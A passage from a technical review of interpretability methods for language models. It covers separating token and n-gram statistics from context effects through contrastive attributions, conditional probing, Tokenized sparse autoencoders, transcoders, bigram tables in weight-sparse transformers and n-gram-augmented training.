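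However, the comparison also cancels everything else the prompts share, such as the expectation that a verb comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing them reveals components that deal with the two politicians, but not those that determine that the answer is a country, which may be the kind that interpretability researchers want to understand. But a skip-trigram such as "keys … cabinet → are" survives a comparison in which only one prompt contains "keys".

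Logit differences can also mislead when an intervention simply damages the model. Damage pushes the model's predictions closer to uniform. If the model strongly prefers the wrong answer, this lowers that answer's score and makes the logit difference look better. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

Some evidence suggests that comparing possible answers draws attention to more distant context. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, scored how much each input word influenced a prediction. For "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary scores tend to be highest for the last word, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When they scored each word's influence on predicting "barking" rather than "crying", the scores pointed to "dog".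 With "walking" as the alternative, the scores pointed to "stop".

Yin and Neubig tested the method on sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar, such as the subject that a verb must agree with. The contrastive scores generally ranked this word higher than the ordinary scores did, and in most cases the advantage was larger when the word was further away. But the improvement was modest. In GPT-Neo, when they measured influence by erasing words, the average of one divided by the word's rank was 0.64 for ordinary scores and 0.71 for contrastive scores, compared with 0.59 for random scores.

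### When two mechanisms predict the same word

Suppose a text mentions Barack Obama and then reaches "Barack" again. The bigram table gives "Obama" a probability of 0.95, and the model gives it 0.97. The log-ratio is 0.02, which seems to leave almost nothing to explain, even though an induction head may be using the earlier "Barack Obama" to strongly increase the logit for "Obama".

Log-odds make this easier to see, since contributions to them add up. A probability of 0.97 corresponds to log-odds of about 3.5. Here are two made-up networks that both reach this total:

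| Network | From bigram parts | From the induction head | Probability of "Obama" | Probability without the induction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Subtracting the bigram table's log-probabilities leaves the same 0.02 in both cases. In network B, this discards a prediction that came mostly from a mechanism the proposal is supposed to keep. We therefore can't infer from matching outputs which mechanism acted. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) demonstrates this with hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, but the sorting and counting networks could be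 told apart by their internal activations.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it. Mueller applies a standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If we remove only one throw, the bottle still breaks, so removing one cause at a time suggests that neither mattered. In a related case called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have hit if hers had missed. The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave like Billy's rock in preemption.

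Mueller also notes that causes in neural networks often add up, so removing one has a visible effect. They do in network B, so switching off the induction head would reveal its role unless something compensated. When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models, but not yet simultaneous overdetermination.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the smallest example of two sufficient causes. Two nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is on or off, and the output is on if either node is on. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, as does one that includes only B or one that includes both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between A and B, since they are interchangeable. But if we switch on either node while the input is off, the output turns on. Only the explanation that includes both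 nodes predicts this result for both A and B.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that switching components off one at a time misses those that can replace each other, and that switching them on one at a time misses those that only work together. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two methods.

Different prompts can partly separate the two mechanisms that predict "Obama". A text that mentions "Barack" for the first time tests the bigram mechanism without an earlier "Barack Obama" to copy. In the story about Barack Keller, the two mechanisms favor different surnames. These prompts show what each mechanism can do, but we have to look inside the network to find out how much each one contributed in the original text.

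### Credit depends on the order

The same overlap affects the loss. Suppose we measure the following losses with different sources of information:

| Information available | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Unigrams | 7.0 |
| Unigrams and bigrams | 5.5 |
| Unigrams and copying from the context | 5.0 |
| All three | 4.6 |

Bigrams reduce the loss by 1.5 nats if we add them before copying, but by only 0.4 if we add them afterwards. Copying reduces it by 2.0 nats if we add it first and by 0.9 if we add it second. Together they reduce the loss by 2.4 nats, 1.1 less than the sum of their separate reductions. Much of the difference would come from tokens like the second "Obama", which either method can predict.

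Subtracting bigrams first gives them credit for the whole overlap and makes copying look less than half as useful as it is on its own. Averaging over both orders instead gives bigrams 0.95 and copying 1.45. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats the two sources evenly, but it only divides credit and doesn't show which mechanism made any particular prediction.

Order can matter in the opposite way too. In the four-string task, the ending depends on a combination of two letters. Neither letter reduces the loss on its own, but together they reduce it by 0.69 nats, so we attribute the whole reduction to whichever letter we add second.

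Log-probabilities have the same problem, even though we can split them exactly. If b is the current token, a is the token before it and c is the next one, then

log P(c | a, b) = log P(c) + log [P(c | b) ÷ P(c)] + log [P(c | a, b) ÷ P(c | b)]

The first term is the unigram estimate, the second is what the current token b adds, and the third is what the earlier token a adds to that. If we start with a instead of b, the total stays the same but the terms change. Starting with the nearest token is natural for n-gram models, but a network doesn't have to combine its evidence in that order.

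The second term is called the pointwise mutual information of b and c. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues looked for bigram and trigram versions of it inside Pythia models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). They trained linear probes, simple models that read a quantity from a network's activations, and measured how sensitive the loss was to the directions the probes used. As a control, they repeated this with randomly assigned values. In Pythia 1B, the sensitivity for the trigram quantity stayed close to the control's throughout training. So a term in an exact formula for the predictions doesn't have to correspond to a direction that strongly affects the network's loss.

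### Measuring information beyond a baseline

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal way to measure what a network's activations add to a baseline. Researchers often train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, such as word embeddings that ignore context, and subtract the second probe's score from the first. This can go wrong when the activations lack something the baseline has. Suppose a layer stores a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it unclear, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this layer does worse than one on the embeddings. The subtraction then gives a negative result, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

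Conditional probing avoids this by giving both probes the baseline:

conditional score = score with baseline and activations − score with baseline alone

For example, suppose a probe's average surprisal about the part of speech is 0.3 bits with the embeddings, 0.5 bits with the activations and 0.1 bits with both. The usual method gives the activations a score of −0.2 bits, while conditional probing gives them 0.2 bits.

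Hewitt and colleagues connect this score to a quantity called conditional V-information. V stands for a set of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The V-entropy of a property Y given some information is the lowest average surprisal about Y that any probe in V can achieve with it. For a baseline B and a representation R,

conditional V-information = V-entropy of Y given B − V-entropy of Y given B and R

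Ordinary information theory puts no limit on the probe. By that measure, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, because one could in principle decrypt it. Limiting the probes restricts the measure to information those probes can extract, but the result then depends on which probes are allowed. In the four-string task, a linear probe given one of the two letters as the baseline and the other as the representation would find no additional information, because it can't compute the XOR.

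The choice of method changed what Hewitt and colleagues concluded about ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers. Information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first of these layers to 0.16 in the second with the usual subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings persisted into deep layers, and only the information already in the embeddings faded. The choice of method did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

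One could apply the same idea to the proposal by using bigram predictions as the baseline and the next token as the property. The score would then measure how much a probe's loss falls when it gets the activations as well as the bigram predictions. Like the proposal, this assigns any overlap to the bigrams, so a strong induction head that predicts "Obama" would still score almost zero.

A positive score also doesn't show that the network learned anything useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. In the paper's test of probing BERT, another transformer, for parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than randomized copies of the model. Conditioning on the embeddings wouldn't fully replace this check, because even random attention brings in some information about neighboring words.

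### How well defined is the remainder?

The third premise was that researchers can subtract the statistics and leave a remainder that doesn't depend too much on arbitrary choices. This is mostly true for predictions. Once we fix the corpus, the context length and the smoothing method, anyone can calculate the same log-ratios. The corpus may not matter much, since Michaelov and colleagues got nearly the same fit with counts from text the models hadn't trained on. Smoothing matters mainly for rare pairs, and a researcher can check whether a finding holds with a different method. The context length matters more because it determines whether something like agreement with "keys" belongs to the remainder, and the choice of length depends on what one wants to explain.

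The premise doesn't hold in general for mechanisms. A log-ratio may be near zero even when a strong induction head is present, and measuring the effect of removing a component can give a quite different result from subtracting its contribution. Researchers can sometimes use interventions to determine which mechanism acted, but only one case at a time.

The difficulty comes from how transformers are built, as a comparison with *Input Switched Affine Networks* shows. The network in that paper predicts text one letter at a time. It starts from a unigram term, and adding the current letter's term accurately reproduces the bigram probabilities. Subtracting those two terms removes an actual part of the computation and leaves the contributions of earlier letters unchanged. A transformer would need a separate part for the statistics to allow the same subtraction.

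## Removing token statistics from sparse autoencoders

Dooms and Wilhelm leave the transformer unchanged and add a table with one vector per token to the sparse autoencoder. The table handles token statistics separately, which they hoped would let more of the features in this Tokenized SAE respond to context.

### Why so many features respond to single tokens

An SAE trains on one activation per token position in ordinary text, so common tokens supply far more examples than rare ones. In a large set of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm found about 2,000 short n-grams that an SAE may encounter more than a million times as often as others. Training minimizes the average error over all positions. A feature that helps reconstruct "the" lowers the error at a few percent of them, while a feature for a rare subject hardly affects the average.

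The activations also stay close to what the current token produces by itself. Dooms and Wilhelm took about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens and compared the activation at the last position with the activation that each token in the vocabulary produces without context. In every layer and model they tested, including Gemma 2B with its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the prompt's last token was the closest match more than 20 percent of the time.

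Activations that are close in this sense can still lead to different predictions, and Dooms and Wilhelm say that activations from short n-grams don't come near the full model's loss. In the Colosseum prompt, the activation at "of" may point in almost the same direction as the activation for "of" alone, but the small difference has to contain whatever leads the model to predict "Rome".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial vectors of 100 numbers. Each vector was the sum of a few of 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four kinds accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, which supports the link between frequency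 and features. Unequal frequencies don't fully explain the poor recovery, however, because the same three kinds of SAE recovered almost none of the features when all were equally frequent.

### How many features are token features?

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, rebuild common unigrams and almost 70 percent rebuild common bigrams. They don't explain exactly how they calculated these figures. The closest test they describe used the SAE for layer 8. They ran the model on single tokens, each preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and used the features that became active to predict which tokens would activate each feature in general.

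Seventy-six percent of the features could each be activated by at least one token on its own. For 39 percent of these features, the token with the strongest effect was a correct prediction, and for 66 percent at least one of the tokens was. These are about 30 and 50 percent of all features, respectively. The test probably counts too many features, because a feature for medicine in general might also become active at "doctor" alone.

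Dooms and Wilhelm also labeled the first 21 features of this SAE by hand. Thirteen responded to one token, such as "told" or "recipe", or to a small set, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

A stricter definition gives a far lower count. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked at the 20 strongest activations of each feature and required that

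- the strongest activation exceed the second strongest by at least 30 percent of its own value,
- one token, in any of its variants, account for at least 60 percent of the 20, and
- the token begin a word.

Only 364 of the 294,912 features in GPT-2 small's SAEs met all three conditions. (Cho and colleagues give the share as 1.48 percent, but they divide the 364 features from all layers by the number of features in one layer.) Of these features, 91 percent were in layer 0, before attention has brought in any context.

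This definition probably undercounts token features. A feature that responded equally strongly to every "told" would fail the first condition, even though it would be the clearest case of a token feature. Dropping only the third condition raises the count from 364 to 4,227. The true share for a middle layer such as layer 8 is therefore quite uncertain.

### A table with one vector per token

The Tokenized SAE changes one line of the standard design. If a is the activation at a position where the current token is t, then

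strengths = ReLU(W_enc (a − b) + c)

rebuilt a = W_dec × strengths + b + T[t]

W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The last term, T[t], is new. It is the vector for token t in a lookup table and doesn't depend on earlier tokens. At "told" in "the doctor told", the table supplies what activations at "told" have in common, and the features have to supply what the preceding words "the doctor" add.

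Dooms and Wilhelm start each table vector at half the activation that the token produces without context. They also halve the encoder's starting weights, so the table and the features each contribute part of the reconstruction at first. Training then adjusts both.

The table needs a higher learning rate because each of its vectors gets few updates. With 12,288 features and 30 active at a time, the average feature is active at one position in 410. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the average table vector is used about 120 times less often. Dooms and Wilhelm got good results when the table's learning rate was up to 100 times that of the other parameters.

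The division between table and features after training depends partly on the starting balance, which the researcher picks. Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much of the token's context-free activation remained in its table vector. In GPT-2 small the share was about 0.6 in layer 5 and 0.5 in layer 11, but a run with a different starting balance could settle near 0.3 and have a higher loss. This bears on the third premise of the argument for subtraction, which was that the remainder shouldn't depend much on arbitrary choices.

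### A token's representation is not its bigram prediction

The table removes the need for features to represent the current token, which is different from removing the token's bigram prediction. At layer 8, the vector for "Barack" may contain its spelling, the fact that it is a first name, and perhaps a push toward "Obama". Turning that vector into a prediction would require running it through the remaining layers. The result would resemble the model's prediction for the text "Barack" alone, and Nguyen found that such predictions are far from the bigram table. The next section covers adding a bigram table to a model's logits during training, which deals with the prediction itself.

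Working on activations has an advantage over subtracting log-probabilities when two mechanisms predict the same word. For example, an induction head and the bigram table may both favor "Obama" after "Barack". Subtracting the bigram log-probabilities can hide the induction head, but the head's output still changes the activation at "Barack". The table vector for "Barack" is the same in every text, so the autoencoder's features have to reconstruct that change.

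The model also uses the directions that token features represent. Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features from the activations of several models and measured the logit of each feature's own token. In 178 of 208 layers, the logit fell significantly more than it did after they deleted comparable random features. In Gemma-2-2B, with one family of SAEs, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Deletions in early layers mainly disturbed later layers, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly. The logit tracks the score for the same token coming next, so it is an indirect measure of how much the model relies on knowing the current token. Still, the results suggest that anyone tracing a circuit should include the table vectors in the analysis.

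In some early versions, Dooms and Wilhelm also removed the token directions from the encoder's input. This made some features harder to interpret. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally activates on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context. Without the token directions, such features tended to stay off, because they combine the token with its context and removing one weakens the response to both.

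### Results on GPT-2 small and Pythia

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Tokenized SAEs rebuilt activations as accurately as ordinary SAEs with about 25 percent fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final accuracy 6 to 10 times faster, although each training step took about 5 percent longer.

For Pythia 1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm report how much the model's loss rises when reconstructions replace its activations:

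| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Tokenized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The table of vectors removes 41 percent of the added loss in layer 12 but 22 percent in layer 20, as one would expect if context matters more in later layers. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap could change with more training.

A Tokenized SAE also has many more stored vectors than an ordinary SAE with the same number of features. A reader of Dooms and Wilhelm's forum post about the method asked whether this alone explained the improvement. They answered that a Tokenized SAE with about 6,000 features beats an ordinary one with about 49,000, although the ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster when training stopped. The two SAEs have nearly the same total number of vectors. Dooms and Wilhelm hadn't run the full-length test at equal size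 that the reader suggested.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more interesting features, so Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each of five SAEs for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The complexity scale runs from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), and the consistency scale from 1 (no clear pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
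|---|---|---|
| RES-JB (public, no table) | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Top-k SAEs keep a fixed number of features active. The best ordinary SAE, RES-JB, has no table and scores 2.5, so the gain over it is only 0.4 to 0.5 points. With 20 features per SAE, a difference that small could easily be chance. The gains are larger over the ordinary SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained themselves. They call the scores preliminary.

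In the reconstruction comparison, the standard SAE with a table never learned its table because of a human error. If the scored features came from the same SAE, a score of 2.9 would suggest that fixed vectors are enough to change what the features represent, and the test would provide little evidence about the value of learning them.

Other measurements don't depend on anyone's judgment. Single tokens strongly activated fewer than 5 percent of the features in Tokenized SAEs, and more features needed at least three tokens of context to activate than in an ordinary SAE. But 10 to 50 percent of the features in layers 5 to 10 were dead, meaning they almost never activated. In some layers this was twice as many as in an ordinary top-k SAE.

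### Interpretable features in random transformers

Researchers often judge SAEs by automatic interpretability scores. A language model reads text examples that activate a feature and writes an explanation of the feature. A language model then receives text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation. The more often it is right, the higher the score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They kept the trained embeddings in some versions and randomized them in others. The SAEs for the randomized models scored similarly to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

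A control experiment by Heap and colleagues helps explain this. They gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that "told" had no consistent embedding. The interpretability scores fell to nearly chance because there was no word-specific pattern for the SAE to find. A random transformer, by contrast, preserves enough of the current token's embedding for an SAE to recover it, and "active on the word 'told'" is an easy explanation to write and check.

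Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models, while features in the randomized models remained tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. The interpretability scores hardly reflected this difference in features.

A high score can thus come entirely from each token always having the same embedding. This strengthens the case for accounting for tokens first, since otherwise we can't tell how much of a good score reflects anything the model learned. The result doesn't show that SAEs for trained models find only token features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that. A natural next experiment is to train Tokenized SAEs on randomized transformers. If the table accounts for the embeddings' contribution, the remaining features should score much closer to chance.

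Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check but randomized the SAE instead of the model. SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They also did about as well when the researchers used features to edit what the model knows. We therefore can't use such scores to tell whether a lookup table improves an SAE's features.

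### Features for surface cues

Some SAE features seem to represent something abstract but actually respond to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took a few of the tokens most associated with each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90 percent of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the features, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate them. No feature passed all the tests for representing reasoning itself.

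Ma and colleagues trace this partly to the sparsity penalty. Suppose every reasoning text contains the cue "wait", which adds a component of strength 1 to the activation. The reasoning varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each, so the two parts are about equally large overall. With the standard SAE objective, perpendicular feature vectors and λ = 0.4, the best solution reduces every strength by 0.2 and sets anything weaker than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but about 95 percent of the other components disappear. This idealized case shows that sparsity can favor a word over the reasoning that accompanies it even when both are equally frequent. A lookup table could replace the feature for "wait", but it wouldn't help with the short phrases that also activated many of these features.

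Another approach is to encode longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained SAEs on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. In a chunk of 128 tokens, a single token such as "wait" contributes less than 1 percent of the average. Using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, they sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and checked whether each feature's top-activating texts shared a concept that no fixed phrase could account for. The texts did for 34.8 percent of the features in a chunk-level SAE and 17.2 percent in an ordinary one.

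The difference was larger for backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the best feature in the chunk-level SAE still detected 66 percent of the passages, compared with under 5 percent for the best features in two token-level SAEs.

One of those two was a temporal SAE, a design from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It divides its features into two groups and trains the first to respond similarly at neighboring positions. The second group is unconstrained and picks up whatever changes from token to token. A Tokenized SAE fixes in advance what the token part may depend on, while a temporal SAE constrains only the context part. The temporal SAE was the best at detecting reasoning in the original passages, so its features apparently depended on the cue words.

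Chunk-level SAEs average over 128 tokens, so they don't show which position a feature came from and can't explain why the model predicted "Rome" after "of". They are useful for finding out what a passage is about or whether it contains reasoning, but much less useful for tracing the steps of a computation.

### A separate route for the linear part

Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that imitate a step of the computation. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output from a few active features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduces the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear route. *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper from Google DeepMind, uses the same design for its Gemma 3 models:

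predicted MLP output = W_dec × strengths + b + W_skip × input

The matrix W_skip captures the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only need to account for the rest. In the 2025 paper's comparison, skip transcoders offered a better trade-off than SAEs between feature interpretability and the increase in the model's loss.

Like the Tokenized SAE, this method gives a simple part of the computation its own route so that the features can specialize. Here the simple part is linear, and it can use context. If attention has brought information about the Colosseum to the position of "of", and the MLP roughly linearly converts that information into a higher score for "Rome", W_skip would do the conversion and no feature would show it. The Tokenized SAE's lookup table couldn't absorb this step, because its vector for "of" is the same in every sentence. The 2025 paper leaves interpreting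 the skip route to future work, so for now the method sets part of the computation aside without explaining it.

### Does the table explain anything?

The lookup table for GPT-2 small contains 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 39 million numbers, twice as many as in the encoder and decoder of the SAE it belongs to. Nobody has interpreted these vectors one by one, so the table may merely store the token features somewhere else rather than explain them.

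A table vector applies whenever its token is present and never otherwise, so researchers know exactly what activates it. With an ordinary feature, they have to infer this from examples and can be wrong. If a later part of the network reads from the direction of the "told" vector, researchers know that it is using information about the current token. The learned vectors are also specific to their tokens. For prompts of 128 tokens, Dooms and Wilhelm looked for the table vector closest to the final activation, and it belonged to the correct last token 98 percent of the time in layer 5 and 88 percent in layer 10. With the original context-free activations, the figures were 77 and 35 percent.

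The table doesn't show which properties of a token the model represents. The vector for "told" presumably combines the past tense, the idea of speech and the expectation that a listener comes next, but the table doesn't separate them. An ordinary SAE is sometimes more informative. Its feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" shows that the model treats these words alike, whereas the table gives each word its own vector. Similar tokens do have similar vectors. The typical table vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with its nearest neighbor, which is often a variant of the same word. A reader of the forum post concluded that a circuit that reads from the vector for "9" may be using a direction shared by all numbers.

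Interpreting the table is a finite problem because it has one fixed vector per token, whereas activations vary with every possible text. Researchers could inspect every vector or train a second SAE on them to find the properties that tokens share. This would still take work, but it would be separate from the study of context.

Tokenized SAEs still have features that capture statistics spanning several tokens. When Dooms and Wilhelm categorized the first 25 or so features of one, only one feature followed an overall theme, movie plots. Seven responded to bigrams such as "shown that" or to patterns such as "in the" followed by any token, and four responded to parts of words. The per-token table can't represent a word like "Colosseum" when the tokenizer splits it into several pieces, so features have to represent it. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to n-grams, but a full bigram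 version would need 2.5 billion vectors. It would have to be limited to common pairs, and features would still have to represent the rest.

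## Models trained with the statistics supplied separately

A complete bigram table is practical if the vocabulary is small. A vocabulary of 2,048 tokens needs 4.2 million entries, compared with 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of about 50,000. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, built such a table into language models at OpenAI and trained it together with the rest of the network. These models had a separate place for bigram statistics from the start, whereas a Tokenized SAE separates out token information only after the model has been trained.

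### The bigram table in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues wanted models whose circuits people could read one weight at a time. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

Such a sparse model has few weights available for storing bigram statistics. An embedding matrix with 2,048 numbers for each of 2,048 tokens would keep about 4,200 nonzero weights, or two per token. The direct path could then represent only a crude bigram table, and the MLPs and attention heads would have to use some of their few nonzero weights for the remaining bigram statistics.

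The added table has a row and a column for every token, and all its entries can be nonzero. The model adds the current token's row to the final logits. In an eight-layer model with GPT-2's usual proportions, the table would have about ten times as many entries as there are nonzero weights in the rest of the sparsest network. Gao and colleagues consider this acceptable because a bigram table is easy to interpret.

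The paper reports that the table lowers the loss, but not whether it makes circuits smaller. Its best-known result is that circuits in sparse models are roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar loss, which it attributes to weight sparsity.

To find a circuit, they took a task with two possible answers and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it with all other nodes fixed at their average values. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. In one task, the model had to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

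The bigram table can't choose between the two marks, because the current token is the same in both cases. The search removes only attention and MLP nodes, so the table stays active in every circuit without counting toward the circuit's size. It could still make circuits smaller by ruling out implausible tokens or by freeing weights for other computations. One could test this by training sparse models with and without the table to the same loss and comparing their circuits.

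### What a jointly trained table learns

Gao and colleagues describe the table's entries as "prior log probabilities over bigrams". This would be exactly right if the rest of the network contributed nothing, but a table trained together with the rest of the network can learn other values.

Let B(a, b) be the number that the table adds to the logit of b when the current token is a. If a token's logit rises slightly, the surprisal at that position changes at a rate equal to the token's probability, minus 1 if that token actually comes next. B(a, b) matters only where the current token is a, so the slope of the total loss with respect to this entry is

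sum over positions where the current token is a of [P(b | whole context) − (1 if b comes next, otherwise 0)]

P is the prediction of the whole model, including the table. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero. Dividing by the number of times a occurs then gives

average of P(b | whole context) after a = share of the time that b follows a

The right-hand side is the corpus bigram probability. Training therefore makes the whole model's *average* prediction after each token match the corpus, but the table alone need not match it.

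The toy corpus about the cat shows the difference. Suppose the model divides all its probability after "the" between "cat" and "mat":

| Context | Next word | P(cat) | Log-odds of "cat" over "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | cat | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| the cat sat on the | mat | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| the cat sat on the mat and the | cat | 0.9 | 2.20 |

The average probability of "cat" is 2/3, as the condition requires, but the average log-odds are 1.00, while a corpus bigram table would have 0.69. If the network's contributions average to zero over the three positions, the table has to supply 1.00, which overstates how common "cat" is after "the".

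Training doesn't settle on 1.00 either. The table could supply 0.69 while the network supplies 1.50, −2.08 and 1.50, or the network could supply everything. The predictions and the loss are the same either way, because the network can add any amount that depends only on the current token and the table can cancel it. In a sparse model, the network would need extra weights to supply the bigram information, so training probably moves most of it into the table. This pressure is much weaker in a dense model. In general, the table holds whatever the other parts leave over, as Elhage and colleagues observed of the direct path.

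The match with the corpus is also only approximate in practice. If b never follows a in the corpus, the entry for that pair keeps falling as long as training continues. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls parameters toward zero, also moves entries away from the values that would match the corpus.

The table still has a major advantage over the bigram subnetworks that Chang and Bergen found. Removing it leaves every activation unchanged, because the model adds it at the last step. The remaining logits depend on how training divided the bigram information between the table and the network, but researchers could set this division by convention. For each current token, they could average the network's logits over a large text and move that average into the table, without changing the model's predictions.

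### Training a network on top of an n-gram model

Li and colleagues fixed the statistics before training the network. They built a 5-gram model from the training text and combined the two as follows:

logits = network's logits + α × log P(5-gram)

They chose α, the weight on the n-gram model, by testing on held-out text. Only the network's parameters change during training.

Training with the n-gram model reduces how much the network learns from words that are easy to predict. Suppose the 5-gram model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.95 after "Barack", α is 1, and the network starts with equal logits for all tokens. The combined model already gives "Obama" a probability of 0.95, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit has a magnitude of only 0.05, compared with nearly 1 for a network trained without the n-gram model. Li and colleagues expected the network to concentrate on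 harder predictions.

They didn't look inside the network to check whether this happened, and the network could still learn corrections to the 5-gram model's predictions. Their evidence is that the combined model predicts text better. On a Wikipedia dataset, a GPT-2-style network had a perplexity of 22.2 alone and 21.3 with the 5-gram model, an improvement of 0.04 nats per word. The 5-gram model alone had a perplexity of 116.4. Mixing the two models' probabilities instead of adding their logits gave a perplexity of 60.2, much worse than the network alone.

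The gain was larger when the text came from five different domains, including law, medicine and film subtitles. With a separate 5-gram model for each domain, one shared network had an average perplexity of 35.3, compared with 40.9 for an ordinary network and 34.4 for networks fine-tuned on each domain. Part of this advantage comes from supplying the combined model with each text's domain, which the ordinary network had to infer from the text.

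For translation, reducing α to zero over the first 10,000 training steps gave slightly better average scores than keeping the n-gram model throughout. But the finished network then has to contain the statistics itself, so they are no longer separate. On a larger translation dataset, the n-gram model hardly helped, perhaps because the network had enough data to learn the same statistics.

Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models*, built a language model without a large neural network. Their model, Induction-Gram, combines the ∞-gram model with a hand-built version of an induction head. It searches the corpus and the earlier part of the prompt for the longest match to the end of the prompt, and uses the longer match if it exceeds eight or nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Otherwise, it looks for similar passages in the prompt,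 using a small transformer trained to recognize when two passages lead to similar next tokens.

With about 9 billion tokens of web text as its corpus, Induction-Gram correctly predicted 42.7 percent of the tokens in the Pile, compared with 22.7 percent for the ∞-gram model alone and 52.3 percent for GPT-2. With 383 billion tokens from the Pile itself, Induction-Gram reached 50.3 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for the ∞-gram model and 64.4 percent for Llama-2-7B. This method, which counts in both the corpus and the prompt, was still 14 points less accurate than a medium-sized language model from 2023. Subtracting only fixed tables would leave more to explain than this gap suggests, because Induction-Gram also copies from the prompt and uses a neural network to judge similarity.

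### Lookup memory inside the network

DeepSeek's Engram adds n-gram information to the residual stream partway through the network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe the steps at each position:

1. Engram replaces variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", with a single identifier.
2. It converts the last two and the last three identifiers into row numbers in several large tables. Different sequences can share a row, which keeps the tables to a manageable size.
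3. It joins the vectors in these rows and transforms the result with a matrix.
4. It multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1 and adds it to the residual stream. The gate is higher when the retrieved vector fits what the stream already contains.

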